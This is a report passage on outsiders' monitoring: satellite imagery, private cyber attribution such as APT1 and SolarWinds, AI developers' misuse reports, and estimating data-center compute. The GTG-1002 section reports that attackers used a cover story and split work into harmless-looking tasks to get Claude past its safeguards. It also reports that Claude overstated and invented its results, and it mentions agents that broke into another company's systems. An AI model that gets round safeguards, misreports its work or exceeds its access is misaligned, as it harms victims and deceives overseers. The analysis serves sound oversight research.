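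Agencies are better placed than outsiders to decide which alerts are real, because they can aim their own radar satellites at a suspicious place or check it against intercepted messages. Secret information can also tell them where to look. In the illustrative example, suppose an informant reveals that all 20 sites lie within a particular 10,000 tiles. The same program would still find 19 of them but raise only about 10 false alarms, so 66 percent of its alerts would be real instead of 1.9 percent. Outsiders can narrow a search this way only when public clues are available, such as the television film Kristensen used.

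Intelligence agencies are less vulnerable to fabricated satellite images because they know where their own images came from. An outside team that buys images directly from a satellite company has similar protection, but a volunteer working from screenshots on social media does not. The Straits Times describes impostor accounts that pose as open-source investigators and appear to undermine the work of credible ones.

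Outsiders' gains are also less secure because they can depend on data and tools that companies control. Marcum and colleagues wrote that their study would have been impossible without free access to images from the company DigitalGlobe, and Bellingcat lost its best tool for locating photographs when OpenAI withdrew a model. Software that a team can run itself is a partial answer. *Pinpoint* (Chuzhoy, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that locates a photograph by comparing it with a large collection of Flickr and street-view pictures, without using a large language model. The paper reports that the system achieves the best results so far on several standard tests, runs faster than recent systems built on language models, and produces results that are easier to reproduce.

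## Private firms that attribute state hacking

Cybersecurity companies gather much of their own evidence from their customers' computers, whereas most outside monitors work with images or documents that someone else supplies. For more than a decade, some of these companies have used their evidence to accuse foreign governments of spying. Attribution means establishing who carried out a cyber operation, from the machine used to the group and the state behind it. Intelligence agencies once did most of this work. Companies now do it as part of cyber threat intelligence, which involves collecting information about hacking groups, their tools and their targets, and selling or publishing the findings.

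### Why firms see what agencies may not

Security companies get their evidence mainly from software that records suspicious activity on customers' networks and from investigators they send to organizations that have been hacked. The investigators can read the victim's logs, copy the malicious programs (malware) and sometimes watch the intruders at work. Mandia (2021) told Congress in *Prepared Statement of Kevin Mandia, CEO of FireEye, Inc* that FireEye was responding to more than 150 active intrusions and had handled tens of thousands of incidents in 17 years. FireEye keeps a catalogue of the traces from these cases so that investigators can compare a new break-in with old ones.

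Legal limits on collecting information about US persons keep American intelligence agencies from simply looking inside the networks that private security firms monitor, but the agencies can watch hackers in other ways, such as intercepting their messages or breaking into their computers. A firm mostly sees the victim's end of an operation, and usually only if the victim is a customer or asks for help. AI developers can similarly observe their own users, and now publish reports on misuse of their models.

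### From traces to a group

The best-known private attribution is Mandiant's *APT1* (2013), which accused a unit of the Chinese army of stealing from at least 141 organizations since 2006, 115 of them in the United States. "APT" stands for "advanced persistent threat", the industry's term for skilled hackers who stay in a network for a long time. In the cases Mandiant could measure, the group kept its access for 356 days on average.

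An investigation starts with technical traces such as internet addresses, malware and domain names. An address alone is weak evidence because hackers rarely connect to a victim directly. They first break into unrelated computers, which Mandiant calls hop points, and attack from there, so the victim's logs can show an address in almost any country.

Mandiant got around this by watching some of the hop points. Over two years it recorded APT1's hackers logging in to them 1,905 times with Remote Desktop, a program for controlling a computer from a distance. The logins came from 832 IP addresses, 817 of them Chinese, mostly in four large networks in Shanghai. Remote Desktop also transmits the user's keyboard setting automatically, and in 97 percent of the sessions that setting was the simplified Chinese used on the mainland.

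Analysts next decide which intrusions are the work of the same people, a step they call clustering. It depends on how rare each trace is. APT1 used HTRAN, a program that relays traffic through a hop point, but anyone could download it, so finding it was only weak evidence of APT1's involvement. A custom backdoor, a program that gives an intruder continuing access, is much better evidence if nobody else seems to have it. But if two equally likely groups both use the backdoor, finding it doesn't help analysts choose between them. Mandiant warns that a custom backdoor is generally insufficient evidence on its own.

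Clustering can fail because groups lend each other malware, hackers change employers, and one hacker may work for several groups. Mandiant found that a programmer who called himself SuperHard wrote malware that both APT1 and other groups used, so an analyst who found his programs on a victim's computer could not assume that APT1 had put them there.

Firms also see different victims and draw the boundaries of groups differently. The Council on Foreign Relations' *PLA Unit 61398* lists six other names for APT1, including Comment Crew, Comment Panda and Byzantine Candor. American officials had already used the name Byzantine Candor in diplomatic cables that later leaked, so Mandiant's findings were probably less new to the government than to the public.

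Hackers can also plant false flags, traces that point to someone else. In February 2018, malware disrupted computers at the opening of the Winter Olympics in South Korea. Part of the malware matched the work of a North Korean group, but researchers at the Russian company Kaspersky showed that someone had forged the match. The United States later charged Russian military intelligence officers with the attack.

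A false flag would have been much harder to sustain in the APT1 case. The hackers would have had to imitate Chinese speakers in Shanghai for years without making a mistake, on computers where they had no reason to expect an observer. Mandiant makes this argument, and it is convincing, though it rules out foreign impostors much better than it rules out other hackers in Shanghai.

### From the group to Unit 61398

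To connect a group to a state, analysts look for evidence about people and institutions as well as computers. Mandiant traced several of APT1's members through their online accounts. In January 2004 a user of a Chinese military web forum, whose email address contained the name UglyGorilla, asked a professor whether China had "cyber troops". That October someone used the same email address to register a web domain that APT1 used for years. The email address also appeared in a hacking website's leaked user list, next to an IP address in one of the four Shanghai networks. On a site for programmers, a user called "uglygorilla" gave his name as Wang Dong.

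Mandiant compared APT1 with Unit 61398, a signals intelligence unit headquartered in Shanghai's Pudong district. Recruitment notices showed that the unit wanted people with computer skills and good English. A memo from state-owned China Telecom described special fibre-optic lines for the unit. Two of the four networks that APT1 used seemed to serve Pudong, and APT1 stole almost entirely from organizations that worked in English. Mandiant concluded that APT1 was Unit 61398. It conceded one unlikely alternative, that a second secret organization with similar resources was doing the same work just outside the unit's gates.

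Much of this comparison would fit any large Chinese organization that spied on English speakers. The location narrows the choice, but Pudong has millions of residents, and Mandiant published no evidence placing a hacker inside the unit's building. Mandiant also relied partly on an American think tank, the Project 2049 Institute, for its description of the unit's mission. The public evidence was therefore very strong that APT1 worked from Shanghai, strong that the Chinese state knew about it, and somewhat weaker that APT1 was this particular unit.

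Mandiant's attribution gained support in May 2014, when the US Justice Department charged five officers of Unit 61398, including Wang Dong, alias UglyGorilla, with hacking American companies. No court has tested the charges, because the men remained in China. The Christian Science Monitor's *Massive cyberattacks from China?* reported that China had called the original report "groundless" and that it was unusual for a company to accuse the Chinese military so directly.

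Mandiant also expected publication to make APT1 harder to track, because the group would change its methods. The company released more than 3,000 technical indicators, such as domain names and malware fingerprints, which other organizations could use to search their own networks but which hackers could also read. Intelligence agencies face the same problem whenever they disclose what they know.

### SolarWinds

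FireEye's discovery of the SolarWinds breach in 2020 is the best evidence that a company can detect a foreign intelligence operation before a government does. In late November, FireEye received an alert that a second phone had been registered to an employee's account to receive login codes. Such alerts are common when a popular new phone goes on sale, but an investigator asked the employee, who had not registered the phone.

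Mandia told the National Security Agency about the intrusion just before Thanksgiving, according to Dark Reading's *Mandia Alerted NSA on FireEye's SolarWinds Breach* (2021). FireEye disclosed the theft of some of its security-testing tools on December 8. More than 100 employees worked on the investigation, which led to a server running SolarWinds' network-management program, Orion. They took the program apart and found that someone had hidden a backdoor in its official updates. FireEye told SolarWinds on December 12 and published ways to detect the backdoor the next day. It also found a feature that could stop the malware from running and activated it with help from Microsoft and the web company GoDaddy.

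Investigators took about three weeks to get from an odd phone registration to a public warning. CyberScoop reported that the breach affected roughly 100 companies, in addition to the government agencies. Mandia testified that victims did not know about the breach until law enforcement or a business partner told them.

Schneier on Security's *SolarWinds Detected Six Months Earlier* quotes a WIRED investigation which found that the US Justice Department had already seen unusual traffic from a server running Orion in late May 2020, but did not realize what it had found. The CIA and the FBI missed clues in a similar way before September 11. FireEye had stronger reasons to pursue its own clue, because it was a victim and its business depended on its reputation for security.

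The discovery came too late to prevent the surprise, since the hackers had already been inside some networks for months. It also depended partly on luck, because the operation might have continued for much longer if they had not targeted FireEye.

FireEye found the SolarWinds breach and explained how it worked before the government did, but the government formally attributed it first. FireEye's *Highly Evasive Attacker Leverages SolarWinds Supply Chain to Compromise Multiple Global Victims* (2020) gave the hackers only a provisional label, UNC2452, although Mandia later said he had suspected Russian foreign intelligence from very early on. The White House formally blamed that service in April 2021. The company did not merge UNC2452 with APT29, its name for a known Russian group, until May 2022.

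### Whose attackers get reported

Companies publish only some of what they find. Maschmeyer, Deibert and Lindsay (2020), in *A Tale of Two Cybers*, argue that free public reports are mainly advertisements for two paid products, private reports for subscribers and network protection. Customers cannot easily measure how good a security company is, but a detailed account of a sophisticated attack on a famous victim suggests that the company's staff are skilled enough to protect them too. Companies therefore have good reason to write about new techniques, important victims and notorious attackers, and less reason to write about a simple attack on a small human rights group that could never afford their services.

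To test this, the researchers collected 700 public reports from 2009 to 2018, 629 from companies and 71 from independent research centres. Only 82 of the company reports, or 13 percent, discussed a threat to activists, journalists, nonprofits or other parts of civil society. That threat was the main subject of 22 reports and a secondary subject of 30, and the other 30 mentioned it only in passing. Only eight company reports tracked the use of commercial spyware, which private firms sell to governments.

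The 13 percent does not prove bias on its own, because nobody knows what share of all attacks is aimed at civil society. The study's figures on APT28, a Russian military intelligence group, are more informative. SecureWorks found that 36 percent of the targets in one APT28 campaign were in civil society and 41 percent were military. Yet only 15 of the 57 company reports on APT28 mentioned civil society, and only two made it a priority. The comparison is imperfect, because it sets a share of targets against a share of reports, and one campaign may not be typical. But it shows that a reader of these reports could easily overlook one of the group's main targets.

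Deibert directs Citizen Lab, the best-known independent centre, so he has an interest in showing that its work fills a gap. The researchers acknowledge that independent centres have their own bias, because the centres set out to study civil society.

In Cybersecurity Dive, the security executive Lenny Zeltser defended companies that concentrate on the areas they know best. If society wants more than that, he said, publicly funded government bodies should provide it. Government reporting would help against criminals and foreign spies, but dissidents often need protection from their own government, which is unlikely to report its own hacking.

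### Citizen Lab

Citizen Lab, a small research group at the University of Toronto, published this kind of investigation before most companies did. In 2009 it described GhostNet, an espionage network that had infected computers in 103 countries. The investigation began with the hacking of the Tibetan government in exile. Maschmeyer and colleagues say that companies copied Citizen Lab's method but chose different subjects.

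By 2018 Citizen Lab had found signs of spyware infrastructure in 51 countries, up from 12 in 2012. A server's presence suggests that a government is using the spyware, but identifying the victims takes further work. On October 1, 2018, the group reported that Pegasus, spyware made by the Israeli company NSO Group, had infected the phone of Omar Abdulaziz, a Saudi dissident living in Canada. It linked the operator to the Saudi government with high confidence. The next day Saudi agents murdered the journalist Jamal Khashoggi, who had been discussing a campaign against the Saudi crown prince with Abdulaziz in private messages.

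The finding was accurate and important, but one day was too little time to protect Khashoggi, even if someone had understood the danger. The group found the infection because it was already studying how governments used NSO's products. A company that served only paying customers would probably never have examined Abdulaziz's phone.

Independent centres also named a different set of governments. The company reports on civil society made 40 attributions, 35 of them to China, Russia or Iran. The independent reports attributed six campaigns to those three countries and eleven to others, including Mexico, Ethiopia and Saudi Arabia. But the centres have far less money than the companies and published about a tenth as many reports.

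### Why a firm might not name a state

These figures cannot show whether companies protect their own governments, because none of the 40 company attributions or the 17 independent ones names the United States or one of its European allies. Western agencies may hack activists less often, or hide it better. But private analysts have exposed Western operations. Companies, including the American firm Symantec, produced most of the public evidence about Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iranian centrifuges and that experts widely attribute to the United States and Israel.

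Describing a program is still less risky than naming the government that wrote it. A company that accuses its own government may lose contracts, and its staff may feel they are helping an enemy. Companies abroad do not have these problems. In 2020, for example, the Chinese firm Qihoo 360 accused the CIA of having hacked Chinese targets for eleven years. Reading reports from rival countries therefore gives a fuller picture, as long as the reader remembers that a company in an authoritarian state may publish what its government wants.

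Pressure can also come from a foreign government. In February 2026 the American company Palo Alto Networks described a campaign that had compromised at least 70 organizations in 37 countries. Axios' *Hackers breach 37 countries in ongoing espionage campaign* (2026) reports that the victims included three finance ministries and five national police and border agencies. The company attributed the campaign only to a "state-aligned group that operates out of Asia".

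A week later, Reuters reported that a draft had linked the hackers to Beijing (republished in Insurance Journal, 2026). Two people familiar with the matter said that the researchers were confident of the link, but that executives ordered the change because they feared retaliation against staff in China or clients elsewhere. In January, Reuters had reported that China had banned software from about 15 American and Israeli security companies, including Palo Alto. The company has five offices in China, and more than 70 people there list it as their employer on LinkedIn.

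Palo Alto denied that the ban had influenced its wording, calling the suggestion "speculative and false". Reuters' sources were anonymous and did not provide the draft's exact words, so outsiders cannot settle the dispute. Some circumstances support the sources. Palo Alto had blamed China for other hacks as recently as September 2025, and its report contained clues pointing to China. The hackers worked hours that fitted China's time zone, and they turned to Czech government networks after the Czech president met the Dalai Lama. A researcher at the rival company SentinelOne linked the activity to China. In May, Palo Alto again named no country when hackers exploited a flaw in its firewalls, though SecurityWeek, in *Palo Alto Zero-Day Exploited in Campaign Bearing Hallmarks of Chinese State Hacking*, thought the evidence pointed to China.

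Specialists could work out whom Palo Alto probably meant. The vagueness matters more to an official who wants to cite the report in a diplomatic protest, or to a researcher who counts attacks by country and would not count this one as Chinese. It also may not have protected the company, because China Daily reported that August that Palo Alto was facing a review in China (*US cybersecurity company Palo Alto Networks faces review in China*, 2026).

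Competition limits the damage when one company stays silent. Within days of Palo Alto's report, Google publicly called China the most active state in cyber operations, according to the Homeland Security Newswire commentary *If We Can’t Name China’s Cyberattacks, We Lose Trust in Ourselves*. The commentary argues that technology companies should put the national interest ahead of their finances. But companies that named hackers out of patriotism would be even less likely to expose their own government. Thomas Rid, a historian of cyber conflict, told Reuters that a company with local staff must also consider whether it is putting them in danger.

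### The case for private attribution, and for an independent body

Private attribution still offers things that governments find hard to provide. Companies can warn defenders quickly, as FireEye did in December 2020. They can also publish their evidence, because they have no secret sources to protect. Mandiant based its conclusions entirely on unclassified information, so rivals could check the addresses and domain names. A private report also gives a government deniability, because the government can let a company make the accusation, see how the accused country reacts, and decide later whether to endorse it. The accused government benefits too, since it can dismiss the report as marketing.

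Researchers at RAND proposed in 2017 that an independent consortium of experts from universities and companies, with no government members, investigate major attacks and publish its findings. Microsoft, which paid for the study, had suggested an organization modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Such a body could state its confidence in each step of an attribution and investigate attacks on victims who cannot pay for an investigation. It might also have helped in a case like Palo Alto's, because a company could hand over its evidence and let the consortium name the country.

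The main difficulty is access to evidence. Nuclear inspectors can enter sites because states have signed treaties that allow it, but the traces of a hack lie in private networks whose owners often want to keep the breach quiet. Mandia told Congress that companies fear lawsuits, falling share prices and bad publicity if they share information. He proposed a confidential reporting programme like the one in American aviation, which lets pilots and controllers report safety problems without punishment. That would give investigators more material, but they could publish less of it, and outsiders would again have to trust conclusions they could not check.

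## AI developers' reports on misuse of their models

Developers of chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude can catch some of the hackers, propagandists and fraudsters among their users because prompts, answers and account details pass through the developers' computers. They ban the accounts and publish reports on a selection of the cases, but outsiders cannot see the underlying evidence.

AI developers' reports on misuse are the closest public equivalent to intercepted communications, because the operators of covert campaigns sometimes ask a chatbot to help them write to their bosses. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* describes accounts that used fake American and Chinese-immigrant personas to encourage an influencer's criticism of the United States. The operators also had ChatGPT polish their work reports, which revealed how they thought about their own security.

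### From debugging help to automated attacks

Public reporting began in February 2024, when OpenAI and Microsoft announced that OpenAI had closed accounts belonging to five state-linked hacking groups, two from China and one each from Iran, North Korea and Russia. The hackers had mostly used the accounts to look up public information, translate text and fix errors in code. OpenAI thought its models gave them only limited extra help. In May, OpenAI reported on five influence operations. Dark Reading asked OpenAI exactly what it did to stop such actors, but had not received an answer when it published *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops*. By October 2025, OpenAI had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks, according to its report *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025).

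Google and Anthropic began publishing similar reports in early 2025. Google also owns Mandiant, the company that exposed APT1. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) draws on Mandiant's investigations of hacked organizations as well as on Google's own model, Gemini. Google can therefore sometimes examine an attack from both the victim's side and the attacker's, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic mostly see what their own users type.

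The misuse in these reports has become much more serious. In November 2026 Google described exploit_agent, software that attackers used to find and exploit software flaws with several AI models, without a person directing each step. Khaama Press' *Autonomous Cyberattacks* (2026) reports that Google's team had never seen attackers automate the whole process. However, John Hultquist, the team's chief analyst, said in Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help* that most attackers still exploit known, unfixed weaknesses, but faster and on a larger scale.

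### What a case contains

In a typical case, the developer labels the actor, sometimes links it to a country, describes the activity, estimates how much AI helped, and reports what it did in response. Developers usually combine evidence from user accounts with the attribution methods that security firms use.

In October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described a Russian campaign to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America. The operators ran a fake think tank and recruited local researchers, who apparently did not know whom they worked for. According to KJZZ's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), the operators also claimed to have posed as an education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding activities about Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whose movement killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian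 outlet had reported one of these events. After a Polish news report about it, a Polish member of the European Parliament suggested barring entry to people who professed support for Bandera.

OpenAI rated the campaign's impact at five, the second-highest level on the scale it used. But the operators had used ChatGPT mostly to write reports to their superiors, and AI-generated fakes were a minority of the work. The rating measures what the whole campaign achieved, so readers can infer little from it about how much ChatGPT contributed.

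The operators' reports were also unreliable. CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* says the operators asked OpenAI's models to find incidents they could take credit for, even if they had not been involved. OpenAI could not corroborate all their claims. Intelligence agencies have a similar problem with intercepted messages, because people also exaggerate to their bosses in private.

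Anthropic's latest report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), covers seven kinds of misuse, from hacking and fraud to weapons development. In one case, a Russian-speaking hacker and his associates targeted more than 20 organizations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Anthropic calls the group GTG-20006 and says its attribution is consistent with public reporting on Midnight Blizzard, Microsoft's name for APT29. The group used AI at every stage, including to rebuild its malware automatically whenever a security product detected it. Anthropic says it disrupted the activity, strengthened its safeguards and shared intelligence where appropriate.

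Readers can check parts of both cases. An influence campaign has to publish something, so journalists can look for the articles and events. For GTG-20006, Anthropic names the malware and includes a section for indicators of compromise, which are technical traces such as domain names. In July 2026, Microsoft had also described one of the group's methods, which involved hotel WiFi. This evidence supports Anthropic's account of the attacks more than its account of Claude's role, because a victim's computers would not show who or what had written the attackers' commands.

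### What the reports leave out

Anthropic says that its published cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel it has found. OpenAI's reports also cover only a few selected cases. Its February 2026 report, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models*, contains seven case studies, four of them on covert influence operations. Such cases show how models can be misused, but they can't be used to estimate how common each kind of misuse is.

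In these reports, developers rarely disclose how many accounts they examined, what share of misuse their systems detect, or how many users they banned by mistake. OpenAI did not disclose in its October 2026 report how many accounts it had banned. Anthropic disclosed more in a separate analysis of 832 accounts that it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. The analysis covers far more accounts than Anthropic's case studies, but it still includes only users whose misuse was detected.

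Developers can report only the misuse they notice, and some of their cases show how misuse could escape them. In OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026), the investigation of a Cambodian scam network began with a tip from WhatsApp. Hackers also use other people's accounts. Anthropic found that criminals had used one victim's stolen access key for about three weeks to attack other organizations.

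Some users divide their work between several companies' models, as OpenAI noted in February 2026, so each developer may see only a harmless-looking part. When someone downloads a model and runs it privately, its developer normally sees nothing. Better detection at the large companies could push careful attackers towards downloadable models, which would reduce the number of published cases without reducing misuse.

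### GTG-1002

The most disputed case is a spying campaign that Anthropic attributes to GTG-1002, which it called a Chinese state-sponsored group. Anthropic published *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* on November 13, 2025, about two months after it detected the activity. The group targeted roughly 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions.

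The hackers told Claude that they worked for cybersecurity firms and were testing defences. Their software divided each operation into small technical tasks, which looked legitimate on their own, and assigned them to several copies of Claude. People chose the targets and approved the most important steps, such as starting an attack and making the final decision about what to steal. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. But Claude often overstated its results and occasionally made them up. For example, it claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work. The hackers therefore had to check everything.

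Anthropic's estimate that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work is hard to interpret. Anthropic inferred it from the speed, volume and pattern of requests, but did not say what counts as a unit of work. In one of its examples, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes. The human share would be between 1 percent (2 minutes out of 242) and 14 percent (10 out of 70) if measured by time, but much larger if measured by important decisions, because the attack could not start until a person approved it. Conventional hacking tools also send thousands of requests without human help, so the volume of requests does not show how much judgement Claude exercised.

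Anthropic also corrected its general summary of the campaign. It first wrote that Claude made thousands of requests per second, and the next day changed this to thousands of requests, often several per second.

Anthropic published no indicators of compromise, unlike Mandiant in its report on APT1, and gave no evidence for its claim that the hackers worked for China. Security researchers were quick to criticize the report. Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher, objected to the complete lack of indicators and thought existing defences would probably detect the open-source tools the hackers had used. Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, doubted that attackers could get models to do things that nobody else could.

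One reason to leave out some indicators is that the hackers relied overwhelmingly on common tools, whose fingerprints would also match many legitimate security tests. Anthropic also says it notified authorities and industry partners and shared information with affected organizations where appropriate, so some of them may have received details that the public did not. But neither reason explains why it published no internet addresses or domain names, if it had any.

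Indicators of compromise would have settled only part of the dispute, because they could show that someone had broken into a network but not that Claude had done 80 to 90 percent of the work. The evidence for that figure is in Anthropic's logs, so only an outside reviewer with access to them could properly check it.

No victim or government appears to have published evidence that confirms the campaign. Malpedia, a catalogue of malware and hacking groups run by a German research institute, lists GTG-1002 but cites Anthropic's own report, so the entry is not independent support. In September 2026 Anthropic referred to the episode only as a "suspected state-sponsored campaign", which is weaker than its original claim, though this may just be loose wording.

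The broader claim about what AI can do for hackers is better supported. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that every class of attacker it had investigated now used the same approach. Google, which has separate evidence, described similar systems of cooperating AI agents two months later. These reports make it more plausible that GTG-1002 operated roughly as Anthropic described, but they don't confirm the targets, Claude's share of the work or the link to China.

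### Why a rise in cases is hard to interpret

Suppose a developer has 100 million users, and one in a million runs a serious malicious operation, making 100 operations in total. If the developer detects 20 percent of them, it finds 20. The next year it finds 40. The table shows three possible explanations for the increase.

| | Users | Operations | Detection rate | Cases found | Operations missed |
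|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 100 million | 100 | 20% | 20 | 80 |
| Second year, twice as many users | 200 million | 200 | 20% | 40 | 160 |
| Second year, misuse twice as common | 100 million | 200 | 20% | 40 | 160 |
| Second year, detection twice as good | 100 million | 100 | 40% | 40 | 60 |

The number of cases doubles in all three versions of the second year. The number of missed operations doubles if users or misuse increased, but falls by a quarter if detection improved. A reader who knows only the number of cases therefore can't tell whether the public is in more danger or less. The number of cases may also have risen because the developer published a larger share of what it found.

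American law requires online services to report apparent child sexual abuse material to a national clearinghouse. OpenAI's reports rose from fewer than 1,000 in the first half of 2024 to about 75,000 in the first half of 2025, but this does not show that abuse became 75 times as common. The company pointed to more users, new ways to upload images and greater capacity to review reports. It put ChatGPT's weekly users at about 100 million in November 2023 and 800 million in October 2025.

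Developers could estimate their detection rates without revealing how their systems work. They could hire testers to run mock operations, then count how many of those operations they detect. They could also use tips from partners such as WhatsApp. If WhatsApp reported 20 scam networks and a developer had already flagged five of them, the developer's detection rate for that kind of network would be about 25 percent. This estimate would be rough, because the networks WhatsApp notices may be unusually easy or hard for an AI developer to detect, but it would still make the number of cases in the developer's reports much more informative.

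### Advertising and embarrassment

Misuse reports can serve as advertisements, like the free reports of security companies. A story about hackers who used Claude to do the work of a whole team makes the model look very capable, and banning them makes Anthropic look vigilant. Anthropic ended its report on GTG-1002 by urging security teams to try AI for defence. According to Khaama Press, Google introduced a security product based on Gemini in response to the threats in its November report.

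Companies can also use the reports against competitors. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026), Anthropic accused Chinese AI companies, including Moonshot and DeepSeek, of copying its models in its September report. The accusation may be true, but Anthropic has a commercial interest in making it, which it doesn't have when it reports a romance scam.

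On the other hand, the reports contain a lot that could embarrass the developers. Anthropic admitted that hackers had fooled Claude with a simple cover story and that Claude had invented results. A developer that describes harm done with its model also gives critics, regulators and lawyers something to use against it, so a company that worried only about its reputation might well publish nothing. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI over an incident in which the company's own agents had broken into another company's systems.

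These incentives probably distort the general claims more than the details of individual cases. A company has little to gain by making up a story about a fake think tank in Latin America, especially if journalists can look for the think tank's website. It has more to gain by calling a case the first of its kind or by choosing the most dramatic measure of the AI's share of the work. Without the companies' reports, outsiders could not learn what these users typed. Journalists could have found the Peruvian school event, but not the operators' reports to their superiors.

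### Voluntary reports and legal duties

Developers publish almost all of these cases voluntarily, and the newer laws on frontier AI would not require disclosure of most of them. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days. The threshold for misuse is roughly a catastrophe that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. A similar New York law, which takes effect in January 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline.

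GTG-1002 came before the California law and almost certainly would not have met its threshold anyway. Anthropic reported no damage on that scale, and the law's cyberattack provision covers models that act without meaningful human oversight, whereas people approved the main steps of this campaign.

The European Union's AI Act is somewhat broader. Since August 2025 it has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. These include deaths, serious disruption of critical infrastructure and violations of fundamental rights. A large theft of personal data might qualify, but a fake think tank with a small audience probably would not.

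The reports required by law also go to governments, not the public. California exempts them from its public records law and will publish only anonymized annual summaries, starting in 2027. Confidentiality may encourage developers to be candid, and officials can ask follow-up questions that the public cannot. But outside researchers will learn less from a confidential report about a catastrophe than from a report about a failed scam that a developer chooses to publish.

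Neither the voluntary reports nor these laws provide the missing denominators. A law might do so by following the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires social media platforms to regularly publish figures on the content they restrict and the possible error rate of their automated systems. A similar rule for AI developers could cover the number of accounts they review and ban. It would still leave out the misuse they fail to detect, unless it also required them to test their systems with mock operations.

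## Measuring AI data centers, chips and talent from outside

Outsiders can measure compute, the computing capacity that companies use to train and run AI models, better than almost anything else about frontier AI. The computers need buildings, power and cooling equipment, which anyone can see from above. Their owners also need permits, which American local governments often put online. By contrast, only a chatbot's developer can see what its users type.

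The most detailed public estimates come from Epoch AI, a research institute. Its *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) announced a database of 13 large American sites with about 15 percent of the world's AI compute. By late November 2026, Epoch AI covered 96 sites in several countries, with a combined 15.1 gigawatts of IT power (the capacity of the computing equipment alone).

### How Epoch finds a data center

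Most searches start with a lead from a company announcement, a news report, a social media post or another database. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes a search for Amazon data centers in Madison County, Mississippi. The researchers knew the county but not the address, so they searched satellite images of the area until they found new buildings on a large patch of cleared land. They then compared the buildings with an Amazon site they had already identified in Indiana, much as analysts had compared the silos at Yumen with those at Jilantai.

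From above, a data center can look like a warehouse or a factory. The researchers look for three features that rarely occur together elsewhere:

- Cooling equipment, which appears as rectangular units with fans on top, around the building or on its roof.
- Backup generators, usually diesel, which stand in rows beside the building and may have visible exhaust stacks.
- A substation, which connects the site to the electricity grid. In the United States it usually looks like a grey slab with boxes and cables on top. In China it is often inside a building, with cables coming out.

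Free images from the Sentinel-2 satellites are sharp enough to show when builders clear the land and put on roofs. Counting the fans on a cooling unit takes images with a resolution of 30 centimetres or better, which the researchers usually have to buy.

Permits give details that images cannot, such as how many buildings the owner plans. Diesel generators pollute the air, so an American data center normally needs an air quality permit, which lists the number of generators and the capacity of each. Owners often install enough backup power for the whole site, but this is becoming less common at the largest AI data centers. Company statements sometimes give the power or the number of chips directly.

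### From fans to megawatts

Almost all the electricity that a chip uses turns into heat, so the size of the cooling equipment indicates how much power the chips can draw. Epoch AI studied the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and built a model that estimates a unit's capacity from its type, its floor area, and the number and size of its fans. Two formulas then convert cooling into power:

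IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

Total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

The cooling overhead accounts for heat from lights and power supplies. Peak power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the ratio of the whole site's power capacity to that of the computing equipment. Epoch normally assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for the biggest cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for others.

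An image of one Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, shows seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model estimates the towers' total cooling capacity at 210.5 megawatts (MW). A permit for the building lists their capacity as 144,480 gallons of water a minute. By industry convention, three gallons a minute can carry away 4,396 watts of heat, so the permit implies 211.7 MW (144,480 ÷ 3 × 4,396 watts). The two figures differ by less than 1 percent.

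This close match overstates the model's usual accuracy. The permit gives a flow of water, and the convention assumes that the water cools by about 5.6°C in the tower. Epoch also adjusted the model after comparing it with known cases, which may have improved the fit. Omaha is one of only two sites where the researchers obtained the true cooling capacity. At sites where they had another figure for comparison, such as an estimate from the number of chips, the model's results ranged from 77 to 118 percent of that figure.

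The building's IT power must be somewhat lower than its cooling capacity. If peak PUE is 1.2, IT power is between about 175 MW (210.5 ÷ 1.2) and 210.5 MW.

### From megawatts to chips

OpenAI's data center in Abilene, Texas, part of its Stargate project, shows how to estimate compute from power. Epoch AI estimates that the site covers 3.5 square kilometres and has eight computing buildings. Six sources, including company reports and the cooling model, gave figures from 139 to 190 MW for the power capacity of one building. Epoch AI chose 147 MW as the most trustworthy and consistent figure.

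With a peak PUE of 1.4, that building has 105 MW of IT power (147 ÷ 1.4). The next formula gives the number of chips:

Number of chips = IT power ÷ (chip power × server overhead × IT overhead)

The two overheads cover the other equipment that each chip needs, such as memory and networking. For Nvidia's GB200 servers, their combined factor is 1.74. Each chip is rated at about 1,200 watts, so it accounts for 2,088 watts with the overheads included, and the building could hold about 50,000 chips (105,000,000 ÷ 2,088).

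The last step converts different chips to a common unit, the H100-equivalent. This is the peak performance of one Nvidia H100, a chip that was standard in AI data centers a few years ago. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force* puts a 72-chip GB200 system at about 180 petaflops (a petaflop is a thousand trillion calculations per second), or 2.5 petaflops per chip. An H100 reaches about 0.99 petaflops on the same measure, so each GB200 chip counts as roughly 2.5 H100-equivalents, and the whole building counts as about 127,000.

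Epoch AI lists 1,019,000 H100-equivalents for the whole site, which is also about 127,000 per building. The match shows that a reader can reproduce the estimate, but it is not independent confirmation, because both figures use the same method. A building power capacity of 139 MW would give about 120,000 H100-equivalents, and 190 MW would give about 164,000.

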